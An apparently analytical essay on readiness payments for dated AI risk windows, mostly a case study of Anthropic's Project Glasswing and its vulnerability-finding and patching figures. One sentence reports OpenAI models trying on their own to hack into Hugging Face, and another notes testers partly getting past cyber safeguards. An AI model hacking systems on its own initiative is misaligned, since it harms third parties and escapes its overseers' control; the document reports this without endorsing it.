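# Incentive payments for safety readiness before predictable high-risk AI deployments

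## What readiness payments are and which AI risks can be dated in advance

A readiness payment is money, a tax credit or a free service that someone receives for being prepared before a danger arrives. Electricity grid operators have paid power stations to store fuel ahead of winter, and governments have paid hospitals to prepare for epidemics. In AI, the obvious recipient is a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It might prepare by adding staff to watch for misuse, testing more before a release, or keeping engineers on call to repair failures. Payments could also go to others who can help prevent harm from a model, such as a hospital with old computers or the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software. Their payment may be a usage credit, which is an allowance of free use of an AI model from the company that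 runs it.

Readiness payments suit high-risk windows, which are predictable periods when harm is more likely than usual. The main alternative is a permanent standard, a duty to maintain a level of safety at all times, backed by inspection or penalties. The argument for paying only during these windows is that peak readiness is expensive to maintain all year and much of it goes unused. But an organisation that reduces its defences between windows may struggle to rebuild them, and some dangers arise at unpredictable times. The choice between the two therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can predict when the danger will occur.

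### Three kinds of window

The most familiar risk window begins when a model is released. Many people gain access at once to abilities that few outsiders have tested, and some of them look for ways around the safeguards. The developer sets the release date, which helps with planning but is awkward for the payer, because the developer being paid also decides when the paid period begins.

Releases also come close together. The research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A scheme that paid OpenAI for heightened readiness from 30 days before each of these releases until 30 days after would have paid continuously from mid-October to late May, making a temporary payment effectively permanent. A payer could avoid this only by selecting the releases that bring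 a real jump in dangerous ability, which someone would have to test for before the release.

The spread of a capability creates a different window for preparation, and most of the writing on dated AI risk concerns this one. A dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, appears first in one company's model, behind that company's safeguards. Rivals then match it, and later it appears in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After that, nobody can withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named the gap between frontier models and widely available ones the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During this limited time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still put defences in place.

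Toner's argument starts from costs. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast once somebody has reached it. Often only a couple of years separate the point when a task needs a world-class computing cluster from the point when it runs on a gaming chip. Keeping a fixed ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would take ever more intrusive controls, so Toner would rather use the delay. Her examples include helping the operators of critical infrastructure to rework their security, building defensive software with the best available models, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. (She disclaims expertise in both cybersecurity and biosecurity and offers the list as a sketch.)

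Holding back open releases lengthens the buffer by delaying its end. Better forecasting lengthens it by moving its start earlier, since work can begin as soon as people see the ability coming. By that logic, the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already started when Toner wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving such help.

Others have reached similar conclusions in different ways. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged "societal adaptation", meaning steps to avoid, defend against or remedy harm so that a given capability at a given level of spread is expected to cause less of it. In the economic model in Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), falling costs steadily increase the number of actors who find a capability worth acquiring. Export controls and limits on cloud access delay this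 for a limited time. Sytsma proposes using that time to put safeguards in place and to control the other inputs an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models are no longer scarce.

Estimates of how long the buffer lasts vary. The most recent one for cyber abilities, dated 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor and for a DeepSeek model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by AISI's measure the buffer has shrunk.

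Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. Requiring an outright higher score increases the lag to six months. The true gap may be wider still, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*.

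Whether open-weight models have caught up with closed ones depends largely on what counts as catching up. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the strongest closed model succeeded in six or seven out of ten. On a separate test of writing exploits, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. A defender who fears a single lucky intrusion would say the capability had already spread by July 2026, while one who fears reliable, cheap, repeated intrusions would say it had not yet done so.

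Closed rivals can arrive much sooner than open-weight models. Anthropic announced in early April 2026 that it was restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected software defenders, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of that class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The window before that happens would therefore close sometime between December 2026 and June 2027.

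Such dating can also be applied, roughly, to a newer capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model with the same skill should exist by about the middle of 2027. That date is uncertain, partly because the network had no human defenders and a router error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI has also warned that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the sudden jumps seen since April 2026.

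A government that begins drafting a payment scheme when a capability first appears could easily use up the whole buffer of six or seven months on drafting, tendering and hiring. The scheme would have to exist beforehand and include a trigger, which is a measurable condition that starts a check, a payment or a duty to perform. A closed model's first success on a hardened test network would be one candidate.

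Elections and other fixed events are the third kind of window. The next US presidential election falls on 7 November 2028, and neither a developer nor an attacker can move it. A payer could fund extra staff from a few months before the election until soon after the count to catch fake recordings of candidates or false voting instructions. The harm is harder to estimate than the date, because many small deceptions may together have a significant effect or very little, and nobody can easily observe the votes they changed.

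Some AI dangers fit none of these. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that OpenAI models had tried, on their own, to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nobody could have known from a public calendar to add staff that week. Toner likewise limits the adaptation buffer to misuse by people and is much less hopeful that it would help against a loss of control over AI systems. Dangers like these offer little basis for a payment tied to a window, and a permanent standard looks more suitable.

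### Why a developer may prepare too little

Even when a company knows when a risk will arise, it may prepare less than the danger warrants, because it pays the whole cost of preparing but would suffer only part of the harm. Suppose a monitoring team costs $5 million for the months around a release and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million, so the team is worth its cost to society. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected saving is $2 million, and hiring the team leaves it $3 million worse off. A payment of slightly more than $3 million would change the decision. So would a rule that made the company liable for enough of the damage, or one that required the team.

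Competition makes this worse. Two developers might both prefer another month of testing, but each fears that the other will launch first and take the customers. Neither would lose ground if both waited, but neither can count on the other to do so. Payments are less effective against this part of the problem. They can cover staff and tests that run alongside the ordinary work of finishing a model. Paying a company to give up a month's lead is harder, because the lead may be worth far more than any monitoring team costs, and only the company knows how much.

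Defenders also face a gap between who pays for security and who suffers from an attack. Thousands of products may depend on a small software project whose maintainers can't afford to look for flaws and would personally lose little if a hospital using their code were attacked. Before a capability spreads, paying these maintainers could plausibly do more good than paying the AI developer.

None of this shows how large the shortfall is at any particular company. Developers have their own reasons to be careful, including reputation, liability and the views of their staff, and some already spend heavily on safety. A payer who assumes the shortfall is large when it is small will mostly pay for work that would have happened anyway.

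### Inputs, availability and performance

A scheme has to specify what it pays for. The easiest choice is inputs, such as staff hired, tests run or computing time bought. An inspector can check these using payrolls, contracts, invoices and test logs. But a company can satisfy the inspector while adding very little safety. It can give existing engineers new job titles, or run a thousand easy tests instead of ten hard ones.

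An availability payment is payment for keeping a resource ready, whether or not it is used. For an AI company, the resource might be a response team that can disable a dangerous feature within an hour, at any time of day, for the three months after a release. A staff rota is weak evidence of that readiness, so the inspector needs to run a drill, preferably unannounced. The inspector could raise a false alarm at three in the morning, see who answers, and time how long the feature stays on. Contracts of this kind often include a clawback, which requires the company to return a payment or pay a charge if the promised readiness is missing. Without one, a company could collect the money without staying ready and hope that no emergency occurs.

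A performance payment depends on what the recipient delivers during the danger itself. An inspector might measure the hours between the first report of a way around the safeguards and the repair, or the share of planted misuse attempts that the monitors caught. This comes closest to what the payer wants, but it has three drawbacks. If the danger does not come, there may be nothing to measure except the planted attempts. The money arrives after the recipient has had to hire people, which is hard on a small firm or a volunteer project. And when a company holds the logs, paying for a low count of incidents rewards it for not finding or not reporting them.

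### What an extra unit of readiness costs

Whichever of these a payer chooses, it has to compare the result with a baseline, which is the preparation expected without the payment. Additional readiness is preparation that exists only because of the payment. A windfall is payment for something the recipient would have done anyway.

Let B stand for the units of readiness that would exist without the scheme and E for the extra units that it brings about, and let the payer give p for every unit. The total bill is p(B + E), and only E units are new, so each additional unit costs

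p(B + E) / E.

If a government offers an AI company $100,000 for every person it employs to monitor its models for misuse during a set window, and the company expands its team from 40 to 50, the government pays $5 million for all 50 but gains only ten monitors. Each extra monitor costs the government $500,000, five times the advertised rate, because $4 million is a windfall to the company for the 40 monitors it already employed.

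The number of monitors the scheme added, and the cost of each, depend heavily on the baseline, meaning how many the company would have employed without the money. If it had already been about to hire eight more, the baseline was 48, and the scheme added two people at $2.5 million each. If it would otherwise have cut the team to 20, the scheme added 30 at about $167,000 each. The payroll lists 50 people in all three cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of the baseline, which the company has every reason to understate.

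A scheme that pays only for staff above a threshold needs a threshold close to the company's true baseline, meaning the number of staff it would have employed without the payment. Suppose the threshold is 40 and the company employs 50 monitors, so the government pays $1 million for ten people. If the true baseline was 40, all ten are additional, the price is $100,000 each, and there is no windfall. If it was 45, only five are additional, and the price doubles to $200,000 each. If the threshold is too high, the company must fund several monitors itself before it earns anything, and may not bother. A company that expects the scheme can also let its team shrink beforehand so that the threshold starts low.

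Headcount is also only a proxy for safety. If five of the ten new monitors came from a rival's safety team, the industry gained only five, at $1 million each. The formula also measures the cost of readiness but not its value, and $500,000 for an extra monitor may still be a bargain if that person prevents a serious attack.

### Existing government schemes

Searches in English, with further searches on the United States and China, found no government scheme that pays AI developers for safety readiness during a set period. The searches did not cover Singapore, South Korea, Japan or the European Union, so such a scheme may exist there.

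The United States comes closest in timing. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order attaches no payment to this early access. Its only passage on grants tells the budget office to find out whether existing programmes have money for applicants developing AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. Officials finalised the arrangement in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, so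 outsiders cannot check whether its terms add anything to the order.

The missing incentive has drawn criticism. In a memo included in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a policy fellow warned that developers may stay away because a better reputation and a working relationship with agencies may not outweigh the time and resources required to take part. The fellow recommended independent assessors and published criteria but did not propose a payment.

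Some local governments in China pay companies for filing generative AI models, but the payments aren't tied to any particular danger. Chongqing gives 500,000 yuan to a company that completes its first national filing of a generative AI model, under the Chongqing Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Policies to Further Advance the "Starry Sky" Action Plan for Software and Information Services* (2025), which offers the money until the end of 2027. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, has offered up to 1 million yuan for the same step, according to the Chinese news site Laoyaoba. Filing involves safety work, but the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* explains that providers of generative AI services able to sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file anyway. In the formula, B is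 therefore nearly everything and E is close to nothing, at least for safety. The cities probably want AI companies to set up there, and the payments may still achieve that.

Grants for safety research are more common. The UK announced £8.5 million in grants in 2024, according to Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*. The *AI Safety Fund* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made two rounds of awards for independent work. These grants may well produce better tests and safeguards, but they do not pay a developer to have people and repairs ready by a given date.

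Because there is so little evidence from AI, the measured evidence has to come from other fields where someone paid for readiness, the winter or epidemic arrived, and people counted the results. The same four questions apply to a power station's fuel tank and an AI company's free credits: what the payer paid for, what changed compared with what would have happened anyway, what happened when the danger came, and what was left when the money stopped.

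## Project Glasswing: free AI use for software defenders before wider release

The AI scheme that most resembles a readiness payment is Project Glasswing, which the company Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic held the model back from everyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software.

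There was only $1 in cash for every $25 in credits. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the cash went to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) said its share would support its infrastructure, security and community, so not all of the cash was for repairing flaws.

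Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). At that rate, $100 million would buy about 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic's own cost was probably well below $100 million, since list prices normally include a margin and the $100 million was an upper limit.

The richest partners, such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could have paid for the tokens themselves, so their credits were probably close to a pure windfall. But they could not have bought access to Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission, so early access gave them something they could not have got on their own. A volunteer project needed both the permission and the credits.

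On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The same announcement contained its forecast of rival models within six to twelve months. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Neither announcement sets a target for repairs or provides for a clawback if a partner finds flaws and leaves them unfixed. In effect, Anthropic paid for the partners to use a model and left the repairs to them.

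### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. The first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the steps for open-source code. Mythos Preview searches a program and produces candidates, which are suspected flaws that no person has yet looked at. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, the model also built a working exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers rely on, and so run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

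Anthropic or one of six outside security firms it engages then reproduces the problem and judges its severity. If the flaw is real and nobody has already fixed it, they write a detailed report for the maintainers, who look after the code. The maintainers decide whether they agree, then design and release a patch. This takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until around 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner.

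Users still have to install the patch. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat sells a service meant to speed this up, so it has a reason to stress the delay. During that time, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel.

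By 22 May, six weeks into the project, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. If the same share of all 6,202 is high or critical, the scans had found nearly 3,900 such flaws.

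Anthropic had reported far fewer to maintainers who could repair them. It had reported about 530 high or critical flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. Across all severity levels, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for the fix itself. Anthropic also conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

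### Firms that repaired their own code

Partners with their own engineers did much better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Using the older release as a rough baseline, Mozilla would have found fewer than 27 flaws without the new model, so nearly all of the 271 would be additional. But Mozilla may also have put more people on the work the second time, which would explain some of the gain.

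Firefox's flaws were fixed much faster, even though it is also open source. Mozilla employs people who know the code, can change it on their own authority, and ship a new version every few weeks.

A less well-known result in the same report supports the same conclusion. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale and weaker than Mythos Preview at this work. The figure is only loosely comparable with the 97 open-source patches, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and a company fixing its own code can skip the outside checking and the formal report. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies being able to skip those steps, and to open-source fixes usually depending on volunteers.

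There is less evidence on the partners as a group. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. That number would be the best single measure of what the credits achieved, since the partners were the main recipients.

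### The model's release after nine weeks

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. The launch came long before the date Anthropic had forecast for its rivals. The company judged that its safeguards were ready, though only a week earlier it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards for such a release.

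The cyber safeguards used separate AI systems to detect requests about hacking and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model that ordinary users got, but without these safeguards. If the safeguards held, the wider release gave ordinary users a better general assistant while helping attackers little. Outside testers had found no general way past the safeguards, although AISI had made some progress towards one in a short trial.

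On this reading, the head start continued after 9 June, but it was less complete than "six to twelve months" implies, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had some of the same hacking ability, came out only 16 days into the project.

The last count before Fable 5's release, dated 22 May, showed 1,596 flaws reported across 281 projects and 97 patched. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed it to a mailing list for open-source security, and the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* still cited the same numbers the week after the launch. So when Fable 5 came out, maintainers had patched about 6% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and most of the candidate flaws had not yet been reported to them. The day before the release, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s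 Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic piece of public relations, noted that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. Anthropic answered that publishing the details of an open flaw puts users at risk. That is fair, but withholding them left outsiders unable to check anything for months.

Access also proved less dependable than cash would have been. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but other Glasswing partners were still waiting. A defender who had built a repair programme around Mythos 5 lost access for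 at least two weeks, in the middle of the period when the model was supposed to help.

### The counts in November

Anthropic (2026) last updated its public dashboard of open-source findings on 2 November. The figures show a much larger operation than in May, but with the same overall pattern.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
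| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Between the two dates the models added about 91 candidates a day. Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, and the total of patches by about three. (It removed some duplicates from the reported total in November, so the true flow of reports was somewhat higher.)

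The share patched has doubled, but it still combines old reports with ones maintainers had received only days earlier. A fairer measure covers only the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, whose 90 days had all run out by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, which is certainly too generous an assumption, maintainers had fixed no more than 39% of them after five months. Counting silent fixes or removing duplicates from the 1,596 would raise this figure. The real share is still probably well below 39%, and Anthropic can no longer explain it by saying that the reports are new.

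The harshest figures come from Anthropic's ledger, which is separate from the dashboard and has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), written by the researcher Patrick Garrity, examined the ledger's 7,349 entries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's breakdown (2026), 5,276 remain after excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Of these, Anthropic had reported 4,866 (92.2%) to maintainers but not yet marked them as fixed, had marked 217 (4.1%) as fixed, and had yet to report 193 (3.7%).

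The magazine describes all 5,276 as validated flaws, which is too strong. Anthropic says it sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that some may be false. Some maintainers had asked for everything in bulk.

The ledger lists 217 fixes and the dashboard 629 for the same date, and Anthropic does not explain the gap. The two records already differed in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly. That criticism of Anthropic's bookkeeping is reasonable, but it also weakens Garrity's best-known claim, that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes in the two months to November. The dashboard count rose by 208 over the same period.

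Garrity's tally gives another reason to doubt the lower number. By November he had traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) to Anthropic's work, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A CVE does not prove that a patch exists, but maintainers commonly publish the two together. The share of reported flaws with a patch is therefore between about 4% and 12%, and the upper end seems more accurate.

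### Duplicates, severity and who is counting

VulnCheck has a stake in the argument because it sells information about which flaws attackers are actually using, so that customers can repair those first. Its September post ends with an invitation to register for a demonstration. If most of the flaws that AI finds are of no interest to attackers, customers need that service. Anthropic sells the model and the scanning product, so it benefits if people believe the opposite. Anyone can repeat VulnCheck's counts, which come from a public ledger, but it is harder to settle what they mean.

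Duplicate findings rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates are evidence of poor sorting. Garrity instead attributes them to delay, arguing that while a finding waits in Anthropic's queue, somebody else finds and fixes the same flaw. But flaws that outsiders already knew about fall under "withdrawn" or get a separate verdict. The duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them and some projects must have received reports of the same flaw twice.

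Delay is also a problem, though its scale is harder to see. In June, Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to report at the pace of the first 60 days. Many candidates would fail a check and never need a report, but the backlog has grown since then and the pace has not risen. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

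Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms review are real, up from 90.8% in May, given so many duplicates and withdrawals. The claim can still be true, because Anthropic counts a finding as real if the flaw exists, even if someone has reported it before or the maintainers decide that it isn't worth fixing. The percentage shows that the model rarely reports flaws that don't exist, but it doesn't measure how often a report was worth a maintainer's time.

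The critics have the better case on severity, although maintainers still considered about half of the flaws they rated to be serious. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The checking firms had already lowered the share rated high or critical to 62.4% in May. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so the comparison leaves out reports they ignored or rejected, and a full count might look worse for Claude.

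Garrity's remaining argument is that attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs. In August he told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that recorded flaws were up sharply while the number that attackers exploit was not growing. This could mean that the flaws were never very useful, or that patches arrived before attackers did. It is weak evidence about the thousands of reported flaws that have no patch, since most of those have no public entry to track. Anthropic forecast that the danger Glasswing was meant for, people using a model of this class without safeguards, was still ahead, and nobody has yet seen how the repaired software fares against it.

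### Reports without human checking

By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000. It said it was limited by human capacity, and it responded by handing the checking to others. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner on 8 October. Maintainers who enrol receive free scans from the company's strongest models, and no person reviews the reports before maintainers get them.

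According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with their verified serious reports. The unchecked reports have no 90-day deadline, and projects can pause them. In a trial, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, said the unchecked reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

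The curl project had a worse experience. Curl is a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the result in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. On 5 November the project received 45 reports of security flaws in one email. Anthropic's scanner had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. After days of hard work, the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the weakness it described.

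VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine both cite an earlier stage of this review. By VulnCheck's count, curl had then published 34 of the reports: the team had rejected 19 as security flaws, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet judged the other nine. The final verdict is worse for the scanner as a detector of security flaws, with 11% confirmed. It is better for the scanner as a finder of bugs, since 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. (Curl had also recently raised its bar for calling something a low-severity flaw.)

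The scan was free for curl, but the team spent time reading, arguing and writing fixes, because the reports were very long and the suggested patches usually needed human work. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. He also said that if curl had not enrolled, someone else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same flaws. If he is right, even the discovery of the flaws was only partly a benefit of taking part.

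### Whether repair labour was the scarce input

For volunteer-run projects, the evidence strongly suggests that Anthropic paid for finding flaws when the scarce resource was labour to fix them. Maintainers asked for fewer reports. The number of patches grew by three a day, while the number of candidate vulnerabilities grew by 91 a day. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in a survey of the industry's response, also reported that OpenSSL's security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list almost unmanageable because different researchers kept sending in the same AI-found flaws.

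The reading is mostly wrong for companies that employ engineers. Mozilla could repair the flaws it found, so finding more led directly to fixing more. A credit works when staff are idle or can be reassigned, and a large firm can move people onto security for two months. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives an exception in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*. Ji says that operators of critical infrastructure find it very hard to patch at all, and doubts how much organisations with few resources will gain. Power and water suppliers were among the partners that joined in June.

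There was also a shortage of capacity before reports reached maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates or had reached maintainers directly, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws were still waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. Professional security firms are paid to do this work, so Anthropic could have bought more of it, up to the number of qualified people for hire. But faster reporting alone would have moved the backlog to maintainers, several of whom were already asking for fewer reports.

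If repairing a serious flaw took one engineer two full weeks at $4,000 a week, each repair would cost $8,000. That estimate is probably too high, since two weeks was the average time before a patch appeared, and nobody works on one flaw for all of it. At that rate, all of the $4 million in donations would cover 500 repairs. Repairing the 3,900 serious flaws projected in May would cost about $31 million, less than a third of the ceiling on credits, so money was not the main obstacle. Maintainers have to understand and trust a patch before they accept it, and no payer can find hundreds of people within a few weeks who already know an old and badly documented program. A scheme meant to start when the window opens would need to have those people under contract beforehand.

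Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion about the aim, though not the means. It said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for groups that patch open-source projects, automate such work or redesign software to remove whole classes of flaw. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objected that "credits are not maintainers" and argued that such a fund helps projects that already have people to use it.

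The objection may weaken as models improve. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and a credit that produces a correct, short and tested patch replaces some labour. By November 2026, curl had found that a few of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but most needed a person to work out the fix. Someone also has to approve each change, and the maintainer's judgement is the last part of the work that credits will replace.

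Any repairs the scheme brought about will stay in the code and carry over to later versions after the credits run out, whereas a team on call lasts only as long as its funding. New code brings new flaws, so the searching has to continue. Anthropic now sells a model for this, Mythos 5, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the launch price of Mythos Preview, and business customers can use it for scans at the ordinary rate. A firm that learned to search its code on free credits can pay to continue, but a volunteer project depends on another offer from Anthropic.

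### Other companies, coalitions and the clearinghouse

OpenAI also vets users through two programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, which Infosecurity Magazine says came after Glasswing began. OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its most capable cyber models only to security researchers, government partners and companies that it has checked. As with Glasswing, the developer decides who counts as a defender. Ji questions whether AI companies should set the terms of partnerships that used to run between governments and industry.

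OpenAI and Anthropic have also given cash. In March 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, they joined Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in giving a combined $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). That total was about an eighth of the value of the credits that Anthropic alone offered a month later.

From May, other companies began to supply the missing labour. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, which they describe as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers. A customer that finds a flaw in open-source code reports it to Lightwell, whose engineers write a patch, build a corrected version and offer the patch to the original project. If the project declines it, Lightwell maintains the patch for its customers. Hellekson said that human engineers would present the patches because maintainers already get more bot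 submissions than they can read.

Lightwell is a subscription service whose early customers include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa, and its engineers will naturally spend their time on software that those customers run. IBM has since offered one part of it free to some 185 universities and 100 non-profit organisations. A similar coalition called Athena, under the security company Chainguard, repairs flaws privately and gives its members hardened versions before the flaws become public, while everyone else waits for the public fix. By early July it had processed over 40,000 reported flaws, 42% of them high or critical.

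Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced at the end of June, is closer to a public service. It plans a shared team to respond to flaws in open-source packages and a standard process for reporting them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both partners. A single place for reports would also help with the problem Torvalds described, since duplicate reports could be merged before maintainers open them.

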